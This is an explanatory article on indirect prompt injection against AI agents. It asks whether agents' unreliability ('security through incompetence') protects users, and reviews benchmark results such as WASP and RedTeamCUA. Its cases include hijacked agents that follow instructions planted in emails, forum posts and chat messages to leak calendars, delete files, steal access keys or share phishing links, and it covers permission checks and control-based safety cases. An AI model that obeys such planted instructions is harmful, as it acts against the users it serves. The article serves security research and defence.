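# Does AI Agents' Unreliability Protect Them from Attack, and What Happens as They Improve?

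## AI agents, planted instructions and the idea of security through incompetence

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, to carry out tasks over several steps. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent can look up a flight, compare the fares, fill in the booking form and pay. To do such work, it has to read material written by other people, some of whom may be hostile. Anyone who can post a comment or send an email can plant instructions that an agent might follow. Sometimes an agent does follow them but fails to complete the attacker's task. Researchers call this accidental protection "security through incompetence", and the worry is that it disappears as agents get better at their work.

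The language model inside an agent takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot click on anything by itself. Software around the model, called the scaffold or sometimes the harness, shows it the environment and carries out the actions it chooses. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, treats the two terms as equivalent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) lists prompts, tools, memory and control logic among its parts. In an email assistant, the scaffold fetches messages from the mailbox and puts their text in the model's input. When the model outputs a properly formatted request to send a message, the scaffold sends it.

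This division of labour matters for security because developers can build safeguards into either the model or the scaffold. They can train the model to disregard strangers' orders, or write a scaffold that sends nothing until the user has clicked a button. A model may also behave differently inside a scaffold than outside one. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody should infer how an agent will act from how its model answers questions.

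### Why a model can mistake an email for an order

Early chatbots held a conversation with one person, but a conversation may now include content from many sources, including the internet, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*. This is a problem because most agents combine the developer's trusted instructions with everything else the task requires into a single input, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stretch of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a test environment for agents, note that models have no formal way to tell the instructions in that text from the data.

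In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) compares this problem to an earlier one in the telephone network. The network carried callers' voices and the commands that controlled calls on the same channel, so a person could whistle commands into the handset. According to Schneier, this stopped working after AT&T redesigned its switches and a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel.

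In an attack called SQL injection, an outsider types a database command into a field meant for a name or address, and careless software executes it. Programmers prevent this by marking the field's contents so that the database can never treat them as a command. But in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no place for such a mark. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user, or highlight which passages are data. Both measures help, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions planted in the data.

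David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with more authority than the person who tricks it. This describes an email assistant well, because it can open the user's calendar and send messages in the user's name, which a stranger cannot do.

People have used the term "prompt injection" since 2022, at first mostly for crafty text that users typed into a chatbot themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads while working for its user. The attacker needs no access to the agent. Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves the text on a web page and waits for someone's software to retrieve it, from active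 delivery, such as emailing a person who uses an assistant. CAISI calls the result "agent hijacking". The attacker's goal is the harmful action described in the planted instructions.

### One email and the ways it can fail

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the ten newest messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains a request for the assistant to send the stranger a copy of the user's calendar for next week. The user would not want that, since the calendar shows when the house will be empty.

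The stranger gets the calendar only if the agent completes every step, and gains nothing if the agent stops before sending it. The agent must open the message and read as far as the request. It must then act on the request, when it could equally well just mention it in the summary. To carry it out, the agent has to open the calendar, find the correct week, copy the entries, start a new message, enter the address correctly and press send, all without going back to the summary partway through.

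Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a similar public contest. A simulated user asked an email assistant for a summary, and contestants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message. A submission succeeded only if the email reached the model, got past the defences and caused the model to call the sending tool with the right recipient and content.

So the stranger's email can fail at several points, and it matters a great deal which one.

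An agent may never open the message that contains the planted text. Asked to summarise ten messages, it may summarise six and report that it has finished. If the planted text was in one of the other four, the user's calendar is safe only because the agent did its job badly. In *RedTeamCUA*, a set of tests for agents that operate a desktop computer, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) warn against taking reassurance from such failures. An agent that cannot find the planted text has not shown that it would resist it.

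If the agent does open the message, it may ignore the request and write the summary. Or it may recognise the request as attempted manipulation, tell the user and carry on with the other nine emails.

A permission check can also stop the attack after the model has accepted the stranger's request and prepared the message. The scaffold shows the message to the user before sending it, and the user refuses. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such a check in ChatGPT. When the software detects that the assistant would pass information from a conversation to a third party, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. The check can work even if the model hasn't recognized the attack, but a request for confirmation only helps if the user reads what is on the screen.

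Finally, the agent may try to follow the planted instruction but make a mistake. It might copy last week's entries, get lost in the calendar's menus, or write the message but not send it.

The agent's incompetence stops the attack in only two of these outcomes, when it never opens the email and when it blunders. In the others, the model, the scaffold or the user blocked the attack, and none of those defences depends on the agent handling calendars badly.

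Sorting real test runs in this way is harder than sorting imaginary ones. An agent that doesn't carry out the stranger's request may have weighed it and stuck to the user's task, or it may have found the request too laborious. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) raises the second possibility to explain apparent resistance in tests where the agent sees the planted text only after clicking a link. Liao and colleagues, who reviewed a set of runs by hand, also needed a category for agents that suddenly stopped acting. Stopping protects the calendar, but it could result from caution or a malfunction.

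### Capability, robustness and two rates

The example involves two properties of an agent, capability and robustness. Capability is how well the agent completes tasks, whoever set them. The usual measure is benign task success, the share of ordinary user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, which Debenedetti and colleagues call "benign utility". Robustness is how well the agent refuses or ignores planted instructions; trying to follow them and failing doesn't count.

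The important part of the first definition is "whoever set them". A user might well ask an agent to copy a week of appointments into an email. If the developer improves the agent until it does this reliably, it will also do it reliably for an attacker who can get it to start. Greshake and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an attacker might not have to script the details of an attack, because the model could work out the steps from a stated goal. On that view, the attacker relies on the agent's skill to carry out the attack, and will have difficulty if the agent has little.

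How capable an agent must be for an attack to succeed depends on the attacker's goal. In *AgentDojo*, these goals take from one to twenty steps. An agent that can't finish a twenty-step theft may still be able to send one email, so even severe incompetence protects against only some attacks.

To separate the two properties, researchers need two numbers. The attempt rate is the share of tests in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal, whether or not it finishes. The attack success rate is the share in which it fully achieves that goal. Liao and colleagues measure success with a script that checks the computer afterwards for the harmful result. Judging whether an agent tried requires interpretation, so they use a second language model to look through the record of the run for signs of an attempt.

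A hypothetical case shows why the attack success rate is not enough to judge an assistant's safety. Two assistants each receive the stranger's email a hundred times. The first starts on the request in 80 trials but delivers the right calendar in only 8. The second starts in 8 trials and delivers the calendar in all of them. Both have an attack success rate of 8 per cent, so they look equally safe by that measure. If both became flawless at handling calendars and nothing else about them changed, the first assistant's rate would rise to 80 per cent, while the second's would stay at 8 per cent.

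Poor navigation lowers the attempt rate too, because an agent that never opens the email cannot attempt to follow the instructions planted in it. A weak agent can therefore look more robust than it is. If it learns to find its way around a mailbox, its attempt rate may rise even though it is no more likely to follow the planted instructions it reads. A low attempt rate is good evidence of robustness only when the agent encountered the planted text.

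### The phrase and the questions behind it

The phrase "security through incompetence" comes from researchers at Meta, who used it in *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for web-browsing agents. It describes a hijacked agent failing to finish the attacker's task more because of its own limited ability than because of any weakness in the attack. Later versions of the paper use "security by incompetence", which a survey, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), explains as attacks failing because of inability, not because of robust defence.

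It is an odd sort of security. Nobody designed it, and it costs the user something every day, because the agent that bungles the stranger's errand bungles the user's errands too. Developers are working hard to get rid of it, for reasons that have nothing to do with attackers. Whether its loss should alarm anyone depends on three questions:

- Did incompetence in fact hold harm down, or did attacks mostly fail for other reasons?
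- Do more capable agents lose that protection, so that attacks which used to fail begin to succeed?
- Does robustness grow fast enough to replace it?

If attacks failed mainly because agents ignored or recognised them, incompetence was providing little protection, and better agents are no great cause for concern on this score. If they failed mainly because agents were too incompetent to carry them out, what happens as agents improve becomes the pressing question, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. A more capable model may also be better at recognising attempts to manipulate it. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering, the manipulation of people into doing what an attacker wants, better than a human does, though it adds that relying on this will not always be feasible or cost-effective. David C's argument is less reassuring. If models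 have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, greater intelligence may make hijackings rarer without ending them, and an agent that is hijacked will be better able to do what the attacker wants.

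## How agent errors lower an attacker's chances, in theory

For planted text to do harm, an agent has to read it, act on it and finish what it asks. The chance that an attack succeeds is therefore a product:

attack success = exposure × acceptance × completion

Exposure is the share of runs in which the agent reads the planted text. Acceptance is the share of those runs in which it starts to pursue the attacker's goal. Completion is the share of started attempts in which it fully achieves that goal. Suppose an email assistant reads the stranger's message in 80 runs out of 100, starts copying the calendar in 40 of them and delivers it in 10. Exposure is 80 per cent, acceptance 50 per cent and completion 25 per cent, which gives an attack success rate of 10 per cent. The attempt rate is exposure times acceptance, or 40 per cent.

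Multiplying the shares gives an exact result even if the stages influence one another, because each share counts only the runs that got through the previous stage. Security researchers often divide attacks into more stages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) has seven, from initial access to the final harmful action. Three are enough to distinguish incompetence, which lowers exposure and completion, from robustness, which lowers acceptance.

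Low exposure can also have causes other than incompetence. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), each extra turn before the planted text appeared cut the odds of a successful attack about threefold over the first three positions, because more tasks ended before the agent reached the text. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate Android apps, removes exposure from the calculation by excluding runs in which the agent was not capable enough to reach the planted text. It also counts an attack as successful once the agent takes a critical step towards the harm, even if the harm is never completed, so its "attack success rate" measures acceptance.

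The completion rate depends on what counts as success. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. The agent took a harmful action involving the attacker's account, address or link in 48 per cent of runs but fully achieved the attacker's goal in only 34 per cent, a completion rate of about 71 per cent. In the tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat program, the figures were 68 and 60 per cent, a completion rate of 88 per cent. Some partial successes would still harm the user, such as a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line.

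### How small errors add up

If any error makes a task fail and the steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* finishes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For a ten-step task, raising *p* from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of finishing from 35 to about 90 per cent.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can finish. If the model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, its success rate falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a success rate of 50 per cent, that is about 7 steps at 90 per cent reliability, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. An improvement that looks modest on a test of single steps can therefore make the longest manageable task ten times longer, for attackers as well as users.

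Their experiments show how far real models depart from the formula. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which took no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant 99 per cent accuracy per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Part of the reason was that models made more mistakes after the researchers put mistakes into the record of earlier turns. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected in this way. In a version that required all the steps in a single answer, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps.

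Sinha and colleagues' task, adding up numbers, is very different from operating a mailbox. They call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where an agent has many possible actions. Their scoring also gives no credit for self-correction. An agent that opens the wrong week of a calendar can often go back, and in such cases *p*ⁿ overstates the protection that errors provide.

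Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar idea to more realistic work. The data, from the AI testing organisation METR, covered 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR measured each task's length by how long a human needed to do it. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those human minutes, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would manage a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks shorter than a minute.

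The half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts that agents can handle tasks about three times as long at 50 per cent reliability as at 80 per cent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the gap at four to six times. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had abandoned the constant rate after a new analysis suggested that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. If so, agents do better than the model predicts on tasks that are long for them, and worse on short ones. Their errors would then offer less protection against long, elaborate attacks than the model implies. Ord calls the task lengths at which agents reach 99 per cent reliability "deeply uncertain".

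An agent's failure rate may not even fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's cannot show how the rate changes as a task proceeds, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps of simple arithmetic chains right in 697 of 800 runs when the chains ended there, but in only 573 when the same chains continued to 48 steps. Most of the drop came from the longer input. An attacker's task usually arrives in the middle of someone else's, surrounded by other text, so an agent may complete it less often than if it were given that task alone.

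### The break-even condition

Suppose a developer releases a more capable agent. Exposure and completion rise, and the attacker is worse off only if acceptance falls by enough to outweigh both. The fall that leaves attack success unchanged is

1 − (old exposure × old completion) ÷ (new exposure × new completion)

Suppose completion is 20 per cent. If it rises to 100 per cent while exposure stays the same, attack success increases fivefold unless acceptance falls. Acceptance would have to fall by 80 per cent, for example from 50 to 10 per cent, to keep attack success unchanged. If exposure also doubled, acceptance would have to fall by 90 per cent.

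The size of the problem depends on how many steps the attacker's goal takes. In the next illustration, which uses *p*ⁿ, exposure stays constant and reliability per step rises from 90 to 99 per cent.

| Steps in the attacker's goal | Completion at 90% per step | Completion at 99% per step | Growth in attack success if acceptance is unchanged | Fall in acceptance that cancels the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
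| 1 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 times | 9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 2.6 times | 61% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 6.7 times | 85% |

Greater reliability adds little for an attacker when an agent already completes most of the attacks it starts, because completion cannot exceed 100 per cent. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) gives an example, using attacks that reach web services through an AI agent. Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build each failed to complete at most 2 of the 40 attacks that were achievable in the test. Execution failures, not selective refusals, explained the differences between the agents, and similar failures spoiled some of their legitimate tasks. Incompetence therefore prevented at most about 5 per cent of the achievable attacks. The figure would be higher if the agents had been given only one attempt at each attack.

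### Repeated tries

An attacker can usually try again after a failure. If each try is independent and has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The chance can be much lower if the tries are not independent. Suppose the 10 per cent is an average over ten kinds of user task, and the attack always works on one kind and never on the other nine. Repeating it 20 times on the same task then leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

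Agents' behaviour on ordinary tasks lies somewhere between these extremes. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. Agents also differ in how consistent they are. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents had four tries at each of 250 software repair tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded all four times on 138 tasks and had mixed results on only 44, so extra tries added little. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66. The four leading agents scored within three percentage points of one another on a single try, but the share of tasks they solved at least once in four tries ranged from 72.8 to 79.2 per cent.

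Jia and colleagues measured how much an attack's outcome varies when the same situation is repeated. They replayed each run up to the moment when the agent read the planted text, then reran the rest several times. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B mostly did the same thing each time, and differences between situations accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in whether it complied. With reasoning, that share fell to 62 per cent. The outcome then depended more on the particular run, which gives an attacker more reason to try again.

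The protection therefore depends on why the agent fails. An agent that cannot operate the calendar at all will fail on every try. But if an agent accepts the request every time and has an independent 20 per cent chance of completing it, the probability that it delivers the calendar at least once in 20 tries is about 99 per cent. The attacker also does not have to send the same message to the same person repeatedly. An attack with an average success rate of 10 per cent, sent to a thousand users, will on average succeed against a hundred of them, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

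### Complications

In the argument so far, completion rises while acceptance stays constant. If more capable agents are also better at spotting manipulation, acceptance will fall instead, and an agent could pass the break-even point without anyone working on security.

Better reasoning doesn't always make an agent less likely to follow planted instructions. When Jia and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B's rate of compliance fell from 42 to 32 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 62 to 80 per cent and Nemotron-Nano-8B's from 6 to 51 per cent. The planted text posed as a message from the user, and an agent that deliberates over two apparently legitimate requests can choose the wrong one. Switching on reasoning is not the same as building a more capable model, but these results show that better reasoning can raise compliance as well as lower it.

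Another difficulty is that the attacker chooses the goal and can pick one that needs little skill. One goal that Debenedetti and colleagues used required an agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to an outsider. Another, from their Slack tasks, was to share a phishing link with a colleague. Attacks in the Slack tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time in 2024.

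Unreliability can also make new attacks possible. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An outsider can register a malicious package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. This is called "slopsquatting", a word coined by Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attacker doesn't have to plant any text for the model to read.

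In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open-source models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates of 3.6 to 5.0 per cent, with the open model no longer an outlier. But the best newer model did no better than the best older one, which had a rate of 3.59 per cent, so general progress had not removed this error. All five newer models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could catch users of several companies' products.

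How often outsiders exploit invented package names is less clear. Churilov followed 2,282 of them, and someone registered 25 within about six months, at least one with malware. Some of the others may have been defensive registrations. Churilov did not test agents that look things up as they work, and an agent that consults the registry could avoid many of these errors. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model is still writing. Checking only that a package exists would not be enough. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), Raj and Sahu studied coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the suspect names they flagged already belonged to low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

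Greater reliability therefore helps the user against this kind of attack. The stage formula doesn't show that an error-prone agent is safer overall, because it covers only what happens to planted instructions and leaves out the harm that the agent's own errors make possible.

### Inability as a safety argument

AI developers sometimes deliberately rely on a system's incompetence when they make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. In an "inability argument", they argue that the system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts ..." (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) and observed that developers at the time largely relied on inability, whether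 or not they said so.

A proper inability argument requires much more than a low attack success rate. The developer has to identify the ways a system could cause harm, choose test tasks that represent them, and show that the system fails those tasks even after serious efforts to make it succeed. Goemans and colleagues list several ways the argument can fail. For example, evaluators may choose tasks that the system happens to do badly, or miss its full ability by using poor prompts or a poor scaffold. Many prompt injection tests could have the second problem. A hijacked agent that gets lost in a menu with one scaffold might complete the attack with a better one.

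Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, add that developers should demonstrate a margin of safety, meaning a gap between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. The argument must also hold for as long as the system is in use, including after it learns or somebody modifies it. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers commit in advance to revising the case when circumstances change. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a similar practice in older safety-critical industries, where the safety case lasts from development to decommissioning. An inability argument that was sound for one model no longer holds for a successor that can do what the first could not.

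Clymer and colleagues therefore rate inability arguments as "weak" in how well they extend to very powerful systems. They expect developers to turn to control (outside restrictions such as monitoring) and then to trustworthiness (the system behaves well even when it could do harm). For the email assistant, control would mean requiring confirmation before it sends a message, and trustworthiness would mean that it doesn't act on the stranger's request.

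The assistant's developer has less time to make that change than the developer of a model that might help with cyberattacks. A model can be useful to most people without being able to break into a power station, so its developer can hope to keep a margin of safety for a while. But the stranger wants the assistant to do ordinary work that its users are paying for.

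## Experiments that separate falling for an attack from completing it

Many tests of prompt injection record only whether the attack succeeded. A few also record whether the agent started on the attacker's goal, which shows how many attacks failed because of the agent's own mistakes. In an early such experiment, from 2025, agents often fell for the planted text but rarely finished the attacker's task. By 2026, the strongest agents finished nearly every attack they fell for.

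### WASP: many diversions, few completions

WASP, the test set behind the phrase "security through incompetence", runs on working copies of GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss problems with it, and the discussion forum Reddit. An agent can delete a project or change an account's settings on these copies without harming anyone. Evtimov and colleagues objected that earlier tests often gave attackers unrealistic powers, such as control of a whole web page. In WASP, the attacker can only post text where any member of the site could, and does not know how the agent works.

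The attacker has 21 possible goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit. They range in difficulty from posting an insulting comment in the user's name to creating an access key for the user's project and passing it to an outside website. Evtimov and colleagues combined each goal with two easy user tasks, such as commenting on a post, and with two forms of planted text, which makes 84 tests for each combination of model, scaffold and defence. In the main tests, the attacker knows what the user asked for, and the planted text presents the harmful action as a necessary part of that task.

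Each test produces two results. A second language model, GPT-4o, judges from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the planted text diverted it from the user's task. An automatic rule checks the website for the outcome the attacker wanted, such as a missing project. The share of tests in which the agent was diverted corresponds to the attempt rate, and the share in which the attacker's outcome occurred is the attack success rate.

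| Model and scaffold | Diverted | Completed | Completed, as a share of diversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, tool-calling scaffold | 86% | 17% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool-calling scaffold | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, research scaffold, text only | 32% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, research scaffold, text and screenshots | 43% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's desktop scaffold | 58% | 6% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's desktop scaffold | 54% | 4% | 7% |

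OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell for the planted text in 72 of the 84 tests (86 per cent) and achieved the attacker's goal in 14. None of the other models in the table completed more than five attacks. The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 also gives 86 per cent as the highest rate at which a model fell for the planted text.

Completed attacks did not always fall as much as diversions. When Evtimov and colleagues moved the developer's instructions to o1 into a different type of message, diversions fell from 72 to 49, but completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13. Most of the diversions this change prevented would probably not have led to completed attacks.

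### Why the hijacked web agents failed

Evtimov and colleagues examined GPT-4o's runs on one user task, with each of the 21 attacker goals, to see what happened after the agent was diverted. They labelled its actions by hand as advancing the attacker's goal, the user's goal or neither. In nearly half the runs, the agent's first action after encountering the planted text advanced the attacker's goal. Sometimes it then returned to the user's task. Often it got confused and clicked on irrelevant things, even though its reasoning still described the attacker's goal.

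Only the confusion is clearly incompetence. An agent that abandons the attack and returns to the user's task may have recognised a mistake or lost track of what it was doing.

The agents were also poor at ordinary work. With no attacker present, they completed between 2 and 21 per cent of tasks from WebArena, an older test set that uses the same two websites. The best agent, o1, completed 21 per cent of these tasks and 19 per cent of the attacks it fell for, as one would expect if an attacker's goal is just another task. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest score on ordinary tasks and still completed more attacks than GPT-4o, which scored 14 to 19 per cent on those tasks. With so few completed attacks, the link between the two kinds of success is loose.

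Part of the incompetence came from the scaffold. GPT-4o's scaffold kept no memory of earlier steps, so the model received only the current page, its address and the user's original request. One of the two forms of planted text told the agent to go to another page and do something there. Without memory, the agent would no longer have that instruction when it reached the page. GPT-4o therefore had little chance of completing half of its 84 tests, but a developer could have removed this obstacle by adding memory, without improving the model.

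The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o-mini is cleaner because both used the tool-calling scaffold, which kept a few earlier pages in view. GPT-4o-mini completed none of the 45 attacks it fell for, while o1 completed 14 of 72. GPT-4o-mini also finished the user's task in only 30 per cent of these tests, against 70 per cent for o1.

WASP may also make some agents look more robust than they are, because an agent that does only its assigned task may have no reason to read the attacker's message. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can complete one of WASP's user tasks, posting a specified comment on a GitLab page, without reading the description that contains the planted text. The paper replaces that task with one in which the right comment depends on the description.

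### WASP with newer models

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a paper on training models to disregard planted instructions, reports in its 2026 revision how often several later models fell for an attack and how often they completed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for the planted instructions in 37 of the 84 WASP tests and completed the attack in 12. Gemini 3 Pro fell for them once and completed that attack, and GPT-5 never fell for them.

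These three models each completed 57 to 60 per cent of 37 ordinary WASP tasks, so the difference in attack success between them had little to do with their skill at using websites. GPT-5 blocked these attacks by staying on the user's task, and getting better at navigating GitLab would not remove that protection.

General skill also did not determine whether a model completed the attacks it fell for. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, succeeded on 62 per cent of the ordinary tasks but completed only 2 of the 17 attacks it fell for, a much smaller share than Gemini 2.5 Flash completed.

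This comparison of models is not controlled, because companies may put hidden defences around the models they sell. *Meta-SecAlign* presents the commercial results only as reference points. The attacks were also fixed, and a model that resists familiar attacks can still fall for new ones. The paper's specially trained version of Llama fell for the planted text in 1 per cent of WASP tests. But in a simpler test, where the attacker only wanted the model to print a particular word, an automated search that tuned the planted text to that model succeeded 47 per cent of the time.

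### Desktop agents: quick damage and slow theft

The agents in RedTeamCUA have more ways to cause harm because they control a whole desktop computer. Liao and colleagues, at Ohio State University, connected a simulated Ubuntu computer to copies of three websites: a forum, a file-sharing service and a workplace chat program. A user asks the agent to find and follow instructions online, for example to install software. The attacker places text in a forum comment, a shared document or a chat message.

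The researchers combined 9 user tasks with 24 attacker goals. They wrote each user task in a vague and a detailed version, and each attack in ordinary language and as code, which makes 9 × 24 × 4 = 864 tests. In the main experiment, the agent started on the page with the planted text, so it could not fail to reach it. They ran each test three times and counted an attack as successful if it succeeded in any run.

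That rule makes the headline figures higher than the rate for a single run. Liao and colleagues also report the shares of tests in which an attack succeeded at least twice and all three times. Adding these two shares to the headline share and dividing by three gives the average success rate per run. The attempt rate can be calculated the same way.

| Agent | Attempted in at least one of three runs | Succeeded in at least one | Attempted in an average run | Succeeded in an average run |
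|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 66% | 80% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74% | 31% | 60% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64% | 43% | 49% | 32% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 48% | 31% | 29% | 18% |
| Operator, user stops attacks | 14% | 8% | 5% | 3% |

On average, GPT-4o completed about two-thirds of the attacks it attempted, so incompetence gave much less protection than in WASP. The attempt rates may be slightly too high because the language model judging the runs counted a stated intention as an attempt.

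The two Claude models in the table illustrate the worry about capable agents. The newer model attempted fewer attacks but succeeded in more, because it completed about 66 per cent of its attempts, compared with 35 per cent for the older one. In a generic scaffold, both models completed about 65 per cent, so testing in more than one scaffold was needed to show that the gain came from the combination of model and computer-use tools.

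Results differed greatly between kinds of attack, which the averages don't show. Some goals involved tampering with the computer, for instance by deleting an important file, which can take a single command. GPT-4o attempted these in 94 to 98 per cent of tests, depending on the website, and succeeded in 90 to 95 per cent, so its incompetence provided almost no protection against them.

Data theft was much harder. The agent had to find a file on the computer, copy its contents, return to a website and post or send them. GPT-4o attempted this in 73 to 100 per cent of tests, but no agent completed a theft through the forum or the file-sharing service. The agents succeeded in 3 to 33 per cent of tests through the chat program, where sending information takes fewer steps. Liao and colleagues conclude that such thefts could become feasible with more capable agents unless developers also make the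 agents harder to manipulate.

Each run lasted at most ten steps, which may have prevented some thefts. For the specialised computer-use agents, a single click could use up a step, and Liao and colleagues say the limit kept some of these agents from finishing the user's task after a diversion. The limit probably does not explain all the failed thefts, since GPT-4o's scaffold could pack several clicks into one step and GPT-4o did no better at stealing through the forum.

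Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, found a similar effect of length in a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini controlled the robots. They measured the share of the attacker's steps that a robot attempted and the share it completed, instead of counting only full successes. When the attacker's goal was to break two objects, the two shares differed by an average of 2 percentage points, and the paper describes the accidental defence as "negligible". Yet with no attacker present, the robot completed the same kitchen task in only 7 of 10 runs.

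When the planted text was in the robot's surroundings, the share completed fell from 63 to 15 per cent for a goal with four steps, each dependent on the one before. The text reached the part of the software that chose the next action but not the planner, which kept producing steps for the user's task. When the attacker altered the task description instead, the planner also received the instructions, and the robot completed 45 per cent of the four-step goal. Its ability to sustain a long attack therefore depended partly on which parts of the system received the attacker's instructions. Each of these averages covers only 15 runs.

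A failed attack can still hurt the user. In one variant, Nagaraja and colleagues gave the robot a false warning that the fridge was faulty and told it to put the food elsewhere. In 9 of 10 runs, the robot achieved neither the attacker's goal nor the user's, and it never put any of the food in the fridge.

### What Operator's checks did

OpenAI's computer-use agent Operator had the lowest attack success rate in RedTeamCUA, mostly because of two checks in the software around the model. One asks the user to approve critical actions, and the other stops the agent and alerts the user when it detects a possible prompt injection. Liao and colleagues tested Operator with a simulated user who approved everything and with one who stopped the attack whenever a check allowed it.

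Attacks succeeded at least once in 31 per cent of tests with the inattentive user and 8 per cent with the attentive one. The attempt rate also fell, from 48 to 14 per cent, because a check can stop a run before the agent acts on the planted text.

The 8 per cent figure assumes that every warning about a prompt injection leads the user to stop the attack and that the user never approves a harmful action by mistake.

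Attacks also succeeded less often when the agent had less to do. When users asked only for information and carried out the instructions themselves, no attacks on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded, though GPT-4o still completed 37 per cent of them.

### Starting at the planted text or having to find it

In real use, an agent has to reach the attacker's message on its own. Liao and colleagues therefore chose 50 tests with especially high attack success rates and reran them from the beginning of the user's task, allowing up to 50 steps. The attack success rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100 to 50 per cent. For Operator, it fell from 94 to 42 per cent without an attentive user, and from 46 to 10 per cent with one.

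Poor navigation explains only part of the decline. The researchers chose these tests because attacks on them had succeeded, so some decline was likely in any repetition. The earlier figures also counted the attacker's best result from three runs, whereas each full-length test has one recorded outcome.

A review by hand of the 50 tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a more direct answer. The attack succeeded in 25 tests. In 15 of the 25 failures, the agent navigated badly and never reached the planted text. In another 7, it said it would follow the instructions but failed to complete them. It ignored the text in the other 3.

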